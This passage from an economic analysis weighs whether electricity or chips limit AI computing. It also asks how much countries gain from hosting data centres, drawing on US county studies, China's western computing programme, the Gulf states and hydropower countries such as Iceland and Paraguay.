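CSIS argued in 2025 that electricity limited American computing capacity more than anything else, including the supply of advanced chips, because the largest cloud companies couldn't power all the chips they had. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said much the same on a podcast late that year. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and was asking the government for faster permits at the time, estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, and that training a single leading model would take a 5-gigawatt site. Because construction alone can take two years, it concluded that developers needed their permits by 2026.

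Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI, takes the opposite view. Energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford whatever it takes to power them. His example is again xAI, which brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

The record so far supports him on the total amount of computing. The power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, even though those were the years when companies complained most about the grid. Other shortages have also become severe, including a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need, which the IEA expects to last until at least the end of 2027. More electricity won't produce more computing if chips can't be finished because memory is lacking.

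But money can buy power only when equipment is available. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the United States is adding barely 15 gigawatts a year of capacity that grid operators can count on at peak times, and that by 2027 the country will have no spare capacity beyond peak demand and required reserve margins. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune that she expects 50 to 60 percent of data centre projects to miss their planned opening dates. Ontiveros and colleagues, however, think headlines about delays are often overblown.

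These views conflict less than they appear to. Electricity can decide where a company builds and how much it pays without doing much to limit the number of chips it runs. A developer facing a seven-year wait in Virginia may build in Louisiana or buy turbines. If it chooses Louisiana, Virginia loses a data centre, but the world's computing capacity grows almost as fast. For a country that wants to attract data centres, location matters more than the world total, so CSIS is right to emphasise speed for that purpose, even if Epoch AI is right about the limits of AI. The grid may also limit companies without billions to spend on turbines much more than it limited xAI.

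### Do power plants follow data centres?

Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, claims to show that companies build new power plants wherever data centres open. If so, a region doesn't need spare electricity in advance. The study compares data-centre floor area with new power plants in 3,005 American counties from 2010 to 2024. When a county's data-centre floor area rose by a factor of about 2.7, the county gained roughly 3 megawatts more new generating capacity a year, or 2 megawatts when Ma limited the influence of extreme cases.

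The evidence on timing is less convincing. Ma also tracked counties before and after their first data centre, and highlights a jump in new power capacity in the third year, about as long as a plant takes to build. The estimate for that year is 1,620 megawatts, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 282 to a gain of 3,522. An effect that large is also hard to believe because the average county gained only about 9 megawatts of new capacity a year.

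The pattern also appears only in the West, where it is strong. It is absent in the South and Midwest, and reversed in the Northeast, where counties with more data centres gained less new capacity. Virginia and Texas, the two largest data centre states, are both in the South. In the West, cheap land may simply have attracted solar farms and data centres to the same counties.

Developers may also choose places where they know that power is coming. Ma tried to rule this out by using the previous year's floor area, but utilities announce power plants years before they open. A developer can read the plans and build first, and the plant would then look like a response to the data centre. Ma concedes that this remains possible. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) raises a similar problem for studies of prices. Ma also lacks data on plant closures and on power brought in from elsewhere.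 Loudoun County, at the centre of northern Virginia's cluster, gets much of its electricity over long-distance lines, so a county is too small an area for this test.

On-site gas plants are better evidence that power can follow data centres, because each plant has one obvious customer. Developers build these plants where governments allow them. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues find that many leading developers plan sites of 5 gigawatts or more, with their own power, in Texas because permits for on-site gas are easier to get there.

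## Does the country that hosts the computing get the economic gain?

A country can host a lot of computing and earn rather little from it. For example, a 5-gigawatt AI site in Texas would cost around $200 billion, based on the estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt in Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). About two-thirds of that would pay for computing equipment, most of which comes from abroad. Texas would get construction work, electricity sales and some tax, while the profits would go to shareholders who may live anywhere.

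### Where a dollar spent on AI goes

Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an account of the filing for its stock-market listing. About 48 cents of each dollar of revenue therefore went to computing, nearly all of it rented. The rest covered researchers, sales staff and other expenses, and anything left over was profit.

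The table divides the 48 cents further, using Epoch AI's cost shares of 60 percent for servers and 7 percent for electricity. This division is based on the assumption that the data centre's owner charges just enough to cover its costs.

| Who gets paid | Cents per dollar | Where the money mostly goes |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 52 | United States |
| Makers of chips and servers | 29 | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Mexico |
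| Builders, staff and suppliers of other equipment | 16 | Partly the host country |
| Electricity supplier | 3 | Host country |

In practice the owner also makes a profit, which was large in late 2026. At November's rent of $2.95 an hour for an H100, more than half of the 48 cents would be profit and only 1.5 cents would pay for electricity. Anthropic rents on long contracts, which are probably cheaper, so the true figures should lie between these and the ones that assume no profit.

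Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, describe where the companies in this chain are. American companies design most AI chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. Much of the server assembly happens in Asia and Mexico. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have 65 percent of the world market for cloud computing. The largest model developers are American or Chinese, with France's Mistral as the notable exception. Nvidia keeps more than 70 cents of each dollar it charges, before paying for research, so a good part of the 29 cents also ends up in the United States.

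A host country with none of these companies earns the 3 cents for electricity and some of the 16 cents. That is at most 19 cents of the customer's dollar, and less after it pays for imported transformers and cooling equipment. If its power plants burn imported gas, some of the 3 cents goes abroad too.

Tax could add a lot to the host country's gain, depending on where the owner reports its profit. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and about $0.2 million a year to run. If the rack lasts five years, its total cost is about $1.1 million a year. It rents for at least $6.6 million a year at the large cloud companies' list prices, which leaves a profit of about $5.5 million. A 20 percent tax on that profit would bring in $1.1 million a year. But multinationals often pay a local subsidiary only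 its costs plus a small markup, and report the rest of the profit elsewhere. With a markup of 8 percent on the annual costs, the subsidiary's profit would be $88,000 and the tax less than $18,000.

### Why firms can buy tokens from abroad

A million tokens of text take up about 4 megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph, so sending them to another country costs almost nothing. When a customer sends a prompt over the internet, the tokens may come back from a distant site with cheaper energy or more spare capacity (*GreenPassport*, 2026). Developers generally charge customers in different countries the same price per token. A German firm can therefore buy the same tokens as a Texan firm at about the same price, even if its own electricity costs three times as much.

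Much of the world already buys AI from other countries. The United States has an estimated 50 to 60 percent of the world's AI computing, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), and its cloud companies serve users almost everywhere. Official statistics probably miss much of this trade. American exports of computer services, which include cloud computing, ran at an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, while the three largest cloud companies had revenue of about $350 billion over four quarters. But these companies also run data centres abroad, and Carpinelli and colleagues couldn't tell how they divide their revenue and profits between countries.

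*Position: LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) calls this trade "token export" and argues that it favours countries with abundant energy. Power prices affect the cost of producing one more token on chips already installed, but if electricity accounts for 3 cents of each dollar a customer pays, tripling its price adds only 6 cents. When data centres compete for customers, much of the saving from cheap power goes to those customers, including the ones in countries where power is expensive.

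### What can interrupt the trade

Laws are a more serious barrier than network delay, which hardly matters for most office work. Some governments require certain data, such as health records, to stay in the country, and these rules split the world market into national or regional ones. Meeting such a requirement adds a modest cost. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic charged 10 percent more for requests that it had to process inside the United States.

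A government can also cut off a foreign customer through sanctions or export controls. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. Microsoft already ran data centres in India, so hosting data centres does not prevent their foreign owner from cutting off a local customer.

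Overcharging looks less likely for now, because many companies sell similar models. Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of sellers' percentage market shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 1,000 for ten equal sellers. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) puts the index at 1,410 for cloud computing and about 1,150 for model developers on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. OpenRouter's customers switch models easily, so developers probably compete less for companies that have built their software around one model.

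However, nearly all of these developers are in China or the United States. Chinese models that anyone can download accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, and American developers' models for 33 percent. A country on bad terms with both governments would have few good models to choose from, though it could keep using any it had already downloaded if it had the chips to run them.

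### What the building boom did for American GDP

The United States should gain more from hosting than any other country, because most chip designers, cloud companies and model developers are also based there. Yet Furman (2026) estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026.

Furman, an economist who once advised President Obama, started with the extra 1.3 percent of GDP being spent on data centres and their equipment, compared with the earlier trend. He assumed that 75 percent of this extra spending went on imports, with import shares of about 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction. That left about 0.3 percent of GDP in spending on American production. He then used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the knock-on effects,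 including higher interest rates that discourage other investment. Adding the stock market boom that accompanied the construction raised the estimate to 0.6 percent.

Official figures for the third quarter also suggest that imports offset much of the investment. According to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), investment in computers and software added about as much in the calculation of GDP growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

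These estimates probably understate what Americans earn from the boom. The price of a server assembled in Mexico includes Nvidia's profit, and the statistics may not fully record that profit as American income. Furman also left out any gains in productivity from AI. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that the services a finished data centre sells could soon add about as much to GDP as building it did. But GDP counts production inside a country regardless of who owns it, so if foreigners own the data centres, the host country's GDP could rise much more than its people's incomes.

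### What happened in American counties

In 2026 several groups of economists compared American counties with and without data centres. Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng found that after a data centre opened, employment in the county rose by about 3.5 percent, wages by 5 percent and household income by about 2 percent, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*. Metropolitan counties got nearly all of these gains. Employment in rural counties did not measurably increase, although unemployment fell slightly. Yue and Zeng think this is because cities already have the contractors, engineers and suppliers that a data centre needs, while rural counties bring them in from elsewhere.

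Developers may also choose counties that would have grown anyway. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only the data-centre growth predictable from two older characteristics of a county, its distance from long-distance fibre and its share of the country's urban, college-educated population in 1980. It combines both with the growth of data centres abroad, which no American county could have caused.

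Employment grew 3.9 percent more between 1995 and 2020 for each 2.7-fold increase in a county's data-centre revenue. When Alvarez and colleagues compared only counties in the same state, the effect fell to 2.6 percent and was no longer statistically significant. A county with many graduates in 1980 might also have done well after 1995 without data centres. A revised version of the study replaced the two original characteristics with others based on terrain and on where networks can join the main fibre lines. It again found more jobs, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the original choice.

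In the original version, total wages in a county rose by 5.9 percent, but the number of tax returns also rose, so wages per return stayed about the same. This could be because data centres drew in more workers without raising pay. House prices rose considerably, which helps owners but hurts tenants.

Dany Bahar and Greg Wright's revised study gives the smallest estimates of job growth. An early draft, *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026), compared counties that had data centres with weighted averages of other counties, and found that total private employment rose by 4 to 5 percent. They then enlarged their sample and compared these counties with places where a developer had announced a data centre but cancelled it. The new results, in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, imply only about 100 to 200 additional jobs in a typical county, with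 no change in wages. By comparison, Yue and Zeng's estimate of 3.5 percent would mean 1,750 additional jobs in a county with 50,000 jobs.

Counties where a project was cancelled are a better comparison than ordinary counties, because a developer had considered them suitable too. Bahar and Wright had only 52 cancelled projects, and some developers may have cancelled because a county's prospects got worse, which would overstate the benefit of the completed data centres. Even so, their result is a strong reason to doubt the larger estimates.

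The effect on local power prices is even less certain. Yue and Zeng found an increase of about 5 percent in the places where they could measure it cleanly. Alvarez and colleagues also found an increase, but it disappeared when they compared counties within a state. That isn't surprising, because a utility often charges the same rates across many counties. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* points out that market rules also affect bills, since payments for future capacity, like PJM's, can raise them before anyone builds a data centre. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* estimates that data centres slightly lowered the national average price from 2015 to 2024.

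### Jobs, and what they cost in tax

A region with limited spare power gets far more jobs by supplying ordinary factories than by supplying data centres. A large data centre uses roughly 100 megawatts, as much as about 80,000 homes, and often employs fewer than 100 permanent workers, or less than one per megawatt. Meta promised 500 permanent jobs at its site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, which it designed for more than 2 gigawatts, or about one job for every 4 megawatts. American industry draws about 120 gigawatts, and manufacturers alone employ around 12.7 million people, which is more than 100 workers per megawatt.

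Developers often promise many more jobs than this. As *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains, the usual models add jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on what the workers spend. With a multiplier of 4, for example, 100 permanent jobs become 400. The models don't subtract the jobs these people would otherwise have had. They also count construction work, which employs many more people but ends when the building is finished.

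Property tax is often the largest local benefit of hosting data centres. The centres can supply a large share of a county's budget and allow it to cut tax rates for other taxpayers, according to studies that Ma reviews. The state legislature's auditors found that data centres provided almost a third of local revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, in 2023.

State governments do less well because they exempt computing equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a 100-megawatt site contains about $2.7 billion of computing equipment, so an exemption from a 6 percent tax is worth $164 million. If the site employs 100 people, the state gives up $1.6 million per permanent job, and more each time the owner replaces the servers.

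A state loses nothing by giving a tax break to a data centre that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Bahar and Wright doubt that tax breaks often decide where the largest technology companies go, since the breaks amount to only about 2 percent of construction investment in the counties where these companies build. The figure is 62 percent in counties where landlords build data centres to rent out, but those data centres bring fewer kinds of jobs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that typical state tax incentives are worth $338 million to a 100-megawatt site over its life. That could well decide which of two similar states a company chooses, but the country gains little if the data centre would have come to one of them anyway.

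Governments can also tax AI without hosting it. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on the tokens that companies bill to users in a country. A company can avoid a tax on data centres by running its models elsewhere, but this wouldn't avoid a token tax, which depends on where its customers are. However, companies would pass some of the tax on to customers through higher prices, which could slow the adoption of AI.

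### What countries gain from using AI

The United States has more AI computing than any other country, but it isn't the heaviest user relative to its population. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated that 28 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, which put the country 24th in the world. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore led with more than 60 percent, and Norway and France were above 40 percent. The estimates rely partly on data from Microsoft's own products, so they are rough. Still, they give little reason to think people need data centres nearby to use AI.

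European firms have become more productive with AI even though the EU has less than 5 percent of the world's most powerful AI computing. Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues estimated in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026) that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4 percent at EU firms, with no loss of jobs. Better-run firms may adopt AI sooner, which could make its effect look larger than it is, so the economists used adoption among similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt it. The gains went mainly to medium-sized and large firms.

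According to Eurostat, 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. If those firms produced a fifth of the EU's output and each became 4 percent more productive, output would rise by 0.8 percent, more than twice Furman's estimate for the American building boom. This comparison likely overstates the gain from using AI, because many of these firms probably use it for only a few tasks.

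Evidence from whole economies is weaker. In their review *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most American firms use AI little or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity appears small so far. They think the recent pickup in American productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Using AI could eventually bring a country much larger gains than hosting the computing, but nobody has yet measured the gains from use well for whole countries.

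How much users gain also depends on what developers charge them. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated that to justify their valuations in the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would need combined revenue of between $733 billion and $2.79 trillion a year in ten years' time, depending mostly on profit margins and the return that investors demand. The upper figure is over 2 percent of today's world GDP, and much of the profit would go to American shareholders. But Peterson notes that developers may not capture most of the gains. If a model helps to discover a drug, for example, a company in, say, Switzerland or Japan that has the factories and the sales network may earn more from it than the developer does.

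### The case for hosting anyway

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the best case for hosting, which is mainly about security and bargaining power. Unlike oil, AI services can't be stockpiled for an emergency, and when computing is scarce, a foreign supplier may serve other customers first. A government can inspect and tax data centres on its territory and require their owners to work with local companies. If AI shifts income from wages to company profits, countries that host none of the business may also lose tax revenue with nothing to replace it.

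Hosting data centres gives a country less power than exporting oil does. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a group of host countries to OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and argue that a country with even a few percent of the world's computing could do real damage by taking it offline. But an oil field stays where it is for decades, whereas servers make up most of a data centre's cost and need replacing every few years. If a host threatened its customers, they would probably put the next generation of chips elsewhere. OPEC's members also mostly own their oil, while most hosts would own neither the chips nor the models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that a foreign-owned data centre doesn't give its host control over AI, and that models fall behind without updates from their developers.

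Data centres might also attract engineers and related companies, as early hydropower did in some American counties. Some evidence supports this. Employment in telecommunications rose by 43 percent over a decade in places that got their first large data centre. The growth was mainly in places where the big technology companies built for their own use. But this is still a small number of jobs, and the location of the most valuable work doesn't seem to depend on where the servers are. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres but no leading model developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, although California is getting few new data centres.

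Security of supply is therefore a better reason to host computing than the hope of a new industry. A government with this aim needs models it is free to run itself and enough computing to keep hospitals, the armed forces and other essential services running if foreign suppliers cut it off. Electricity is a small part of the cost, so the government doesn't need cheap power, but it does need to be able to connect a data centre to the grid.

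## What do countries with cheap or expensive power show?

Paraguay generates nearly as much electricity per person as Japan, almost all of it from dams, but its income per person is about a fifth of Japan's. A comparison like this can test whether cheap power is enough to make a country rich and whether a country can get rich without it, but it can't measure how much electricity matters.

If cheap and abundant electricity decides which countries are competitive, China, the Gulf states, Iceland, Norway and Paraguay should do well because they have plenty of it. Ireland, Japan and Singapore should do badly because their power is expensive or scarce. France has a surplus that it is offering to AI companies. The table gives round figures, mostly for 2024. Paraguay's electricity figure includes its half of two dams it shares with its neighbours, and Ireland's income figure leaves out most of the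 profits that multinationals report there.

| Country | Electricity generated per person, kWh | Main sources | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 50,000 | Hydropower, geothermal | $83,000 |
| Norway | 28,000 | Hydropower | $87,000 |
| United Arab Emirates | 15,000 | Gas, nuclear, solar | $50,000 |
| Singapore | 9,500 | Imported gas | $91,000 |
| France | 8,000 | Nuclear | $46,000 |
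| Japan | 8,000 | Imported gas and coal | $32,000 |
| China | 7,500 | Coal, hydropower, wind, solar | $13,000 |
| Paraguay | 7,000 | Hydropower | $7,000 |
| Ireland | 6,000 | Gas, wind | $65,000 |

### China has the power but not the chips

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). China also connects new users quickly. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that Chinese companies routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under 12 months, while new sites in northern Virginia wait five to seven years for electricity. If quick access to electricity decided where computing goes, China should have most of it.

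Everlyn and colleagues count just over 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States. Relative to the electricity each country generates, the United States has more than five times as much data-centre capacity as China. These figures are rough, because published estimates for China differ fifteenfold. But a Chinese engineer quoted by Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, puts 21 percent of the world's computing capacity in China and 46 percent in the United States, a ratio similar to that of the gigawatt counts.

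A Reuters analysis from around the end of 2025, reprinted in The Daily Star as *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*, concluded that China's power advantage "has not translated into AI gains yet". It cited a forecast by the brokerage Bernstein that all Chinese firms would invest $147 billion in AI in 2027, less than Amazon's expected total investment that year. Reuters named American controls on chip exports as the main obstacle.

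The same analysis cites an estimate that Chinese industrial power is 30 percent cheaper than American power. But in the IEA's figures for energy-intensive firms, Chinese power is more expensive, at 7.7 cents per kilowatt-hour against 6.3 cents in the United States. China's advantage over the United States is therefore much clearer in the quantity of power than in its price.

Data centres are also a small part of Chinese demand. China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) reports a forecast of 774 terawatt-hours for 2030, above the 479 in the Reuters analysis. Even the higher forecast implies an increase of less than 600 terawatt-hours over several years, while China's total demand grew by around 500 terawatt-hours in 2025 alone.

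Local governments in China have tried to use cheap power to make up for less efficient chips. They cut electricity bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres after technology companies complained that Chinese chips used too much power, according to Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025). Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) adds that the discount is for data centres that use domestic chips.

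SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system needs about 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's comparable rack for the same computing. Work that takes 100 kilowatts on Nvidia chips costs $8.40 an hour in electricity at the average American industrial price. On Huawei's system, the same work takes 230 kilowatts, which costs $17.70 an hour at 7.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $8.90 with a 50 percent subsidy. The subsidy therefore offsets almost all the extra electricity cost, but it doesn't make the chips cheaper or shorten the wait for them. According to an analysis reported in Huang (2026), *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs*, restricted access to high-end chips is the most critical cost burden for Chinese data centres.

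### Moving computing to the cheap power

China has made the largest attempt to put data centres where power is cheap. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, launched in 2022, encourages companies to build in the west, near large solar and wind farms, and process data from the crowded east there, according to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published by an Australian security think tank in May 2026, says small solar projects in the west could sell power for as little as 0.19 yuan (about 2.7 cents) per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan (6.1 cents) in parts of the east.

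Developers built 633 large data centres under the programme by 2024. Provincial officials competed for them with subsidies, low rents and tax breaks because new construction raised local GDP. Shaanxi was not one of the chosen regions but built 22 large data centres, hoping to be chosen too.

Many of the new buildings stood largely empty. Developing Telecoms, summarising a Reuters report from July 2025, gives utilisation rates as low as 20 to 30 percent. The official target was more than 60 percent. Developing Telecoms also reports that over 100 projects were cancelled in 2024.

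Idle equipment costs far more than cheap power saves. An H100 chip costs $1.30 an hour before electricity. That comes to $2.17 per useful hour if the chip is busy 60 percent of the time, and $5.20 if it is busy 25 percent of the time. Moving it from an eastern province with expensive power to a western one with cheap power would save about 4 cents of electricity an hour. Many of the idle sites hold ordinary servers or none at all, so both the loss and the saving are usually smaller.

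Reuters and The Strategist both blame network delay, among other things. For AI, delay alone is a weak explanation, because the roughly 1,600 kilometres between Shanghai and Guiyang, the capital of the western province of Guizhou, add as little as 16 milliseconds to a reply. The Strategist also describes shortages of fibre capacity, skilled workers and local customers, which are more convincing reasons.

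Much of the capacity was also unsuited to AI companies. Everlyn and colleagues explain that Chinese developers built for many small customers, before AI companies wanted huge clusters. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributes idle lower-grade capacity partly to incompatible software. China therefore has spare lower-grade capacity but too little advanced capacity. An industry manager quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* said that places with cheap power lack customers and that power is short where the customers are.

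The programme hasn't used up the west's spare electricity either. Grid operators turned away 6.6 percent of China's solar power in the first half of 2025, up from 3.9 percent a year earlier. In Tibet they turned away 34 percent. Guizhou, the province that officials most often cite as a success, has not made a profit on its data centres. President Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to invest in AI and computing. By July 2025, according to Malay Mail (2025), the government was reviewing the whole sector and planning a state-run cloud service to sell surplus computing power.

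Everlyn and colleagues think it is out of date to describe the west as empty. They agree that vacancy is high, but find that large AI companies are now moving inland and filling new sites quickly. Investment by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu more than doubled in a year, to $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Their firm sells data on these buildings and has the most detailed count. The programme's first wave went badly mainly because officials built before there were customers. Cheap power may still attract a good deal of computing once there is demand for it.

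### A worse chip shortage in late 2026

Chinese demand for AI grew so fast in 2026 that the shortage of good chips became the main problem. In July, the government let companies buy Nvidia's H200 to ease a bottleneck in training, according to The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026). Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that Huawei had sold out of its Ascend 910C by August, and that domestic chips still couldn't fully replace the H200. China started up its first entirely domestic cluster of 100,000 AI chips that summer. The cluster could meet 5 to 10 percent of the country's demand for tokens, according to Li (2026) in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in a state-run newspaper.

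Chinese companies also rented computing abroad. By late 2026 this supplied about 30 percent of their AI computing power, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The overseas computing was equivalent to about a million H100s, which with cooling use 9.6 terawatt-hours a year, less than 0.1 percent of what China generates. The companies could easily have powered the chips at home, but went to Malaysia and elsewhere because they could get the chips there. This is strong evidence that chips, rather than electricity, limited them.

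The United States then restricted this route too. In November, the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports issued a rule to stop customers from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence if they use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Chinese firms had expected a rule like this and were already hurrying to rent foreign capacity, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

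The rule took effect on 19 November. Tencent's president said that reduced access could delay a future model, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Kok and colleagues also report that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, that China's top chipmaker, SMIC, is running at 98 percent of capacity, and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips.

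Power could become more valuable to China if its factories can make enough chips. Trivium China expects data-centre construction to accelerate sharply at that point. Xie (2026), in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so price will decide the contest and electricity will decide the price. But electricity is only about 7 percent of the cost of a data centre with Nvidia's chips. The share would be larger with Chinese chips, which are less efficient, so cheap power would help China mainly by offsetting that inefficiency.

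Chinese AI models have won many users, as their lead on OpenRouter shows, although their developers had much less computing power than American ones. These developers have earned little from them so far. Zhipu, one of the better known, lost 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, over 12 times its revenue, in a market where companies kept undercutting one another's prices. The benefit of cheap power is clearer in heavy industry, where China makes nearly 60 percent of the world's aluminium.

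### The Gulf states have energy and money

The United Arab Emirates has almost everything an AI company could want from a power system. McGeady and Riess's *Great Power Competition* lists 5.6 gigawatts of recent nuclear capacity, a 5-gigawatt expansion of gas power and a 1-gigawatt solar project with storage. The Emirati company G42 plans to expand the country's data centres to 5 gigawatts, and the government has oil money to pay for them. Cheap gas had already attracted aluminium producers to the Gulf states, which together make around 8 percent of the world's supply.

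Cooling offsets some of the advantage of cheap power in hot countries. One survey found that it takes over 40 percent of the electricity in Emirati data centres, so they use at least 1.67 kilowatt-hours for each one that reaches the computers. If power cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, each kilowatt-hour reaching the computers would cost at least 8.3 cents. At Norway's price of 4.7 cents and the 14 percent overhead in Epoch AI's model, it would cost 5.4 cents. New AI sites probably cool more efficiently than those in the survey.

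The Gulf's AI plans depend much more on American permission to buy chips than on electricity, since Gulf governments can build power plants whenever they like. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each. At 2.2 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would draw 77 megawatts, less than 2 percent of the planned 5 gigawatts. The November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, including one that has long contained the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

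War is the other constraint. In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Customers lost cloud services, and Amazon advised them to move their work to other regions. Investors will presumably want compensation for this risk. A 1-gigawatt AI site costs about $41 billion. If insuring it against attack cost an extra 0.5 percent of its value each year, the owner would pay $205 million a year, or 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, which could cancel most of the Gulf's advantage in power prices.

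It is too early to say what the Gulf will earn from hosting data centres. Its wealth still comes mainly from oil and gas. The UAE has also been investing in computing abroad, including a data centre in France that may cost €50 billion and a $25 billion partnership to power data centres in the United States. If these investments succeed, the UAE will profit as an owner without needing cheap power at home.

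### Three countries with cheap hydropower

Iceland, Norway and Paraguay have had abundant hydropower for decades, so any benefits have had time to appear.

Iceland has cheap, abundant electricity. Its three aluminium smelters use about 60 percent of it but employ less than 1 percent of the country's workers. The smelters import their ore and belong to foreign companies, so Iceland earns wages, taxes and payments for power, while the profits go abroad. Fishing and tourism employ far more people. Cheap power and cold air have also attracted data centres, but they still use only a few percent of the electricity. When power ran short in the dry winter of 2021–22, the national power company reduced deliveries to smelters and turned away new bitcoin miners.

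Norway kept more of the gain. The state and local governments own about 90 percent of its hydropower, and a special tax takes 45 percent of the profit above a normal return. But Norway also found oil, and its oil fund holds roughly $2 trillion, more than $300,000 for each inhabitant, so Norwegian incomes can't show how much hydropower contributed. Comparing Denmark with Sweden is more informative. Sweden has some of the cheapest electricity in Europe and Denmark has almost no hydropower, yet income per person is about $14,000 higher in Denmark.

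Paraguay owns half of Itaipú, a 14-gigawatt dam on its border with Brazil that has produced power since 1984. Under a 1973 treaty, each country must offer the other any power it doesn't use, for a payment the two governments set. For decades Paraguay used only a small part of its half and sent the rest to Brazil. Many Paraguayans blame the treaty for their country's poverty, since Brazil paid far less than the power would have fetched on the market.

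A higher price would have helped Paraguay only slightly. If it sold 15 terawatt-hours a year for 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would earn $750 million, or about $115 per person, which is less than 2 percent of the average income. Electricity is too cheap for a country of this size to get rich by selling it, so the larger gains would have to come from using it.

Paraguay has struggled to turn its cheap power into industry. Its distribution grid loses around a quarter of the power that enters it, and is weak enough that factories can face blackouts despite the country's huge surplus. Paraguay is also landlocked, has few engineers, and exports mainly soya, beef and electricity. Bitcoin miners came, but some left after the state utility raised their tariffs in 2024. The economy has grown reasonably well since the early 2000s, and might have grown less without the Itaipu dam. But after forty years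 of cheap power, Paraguay's income per person is still less than a tenth of Iceland's.

### Rich countries with expensive or scarce power

Ireland attracted data centres even though its electricity is among the most expensive in Europe. Data centres used 5 percent of the country's electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024, and projects already under contract could raise this to 31 percent by 2034, according to the regulator's figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). McGeady and Riess attribute the growth to undersea fibre, tax incentives, EU membership and a cool climate.

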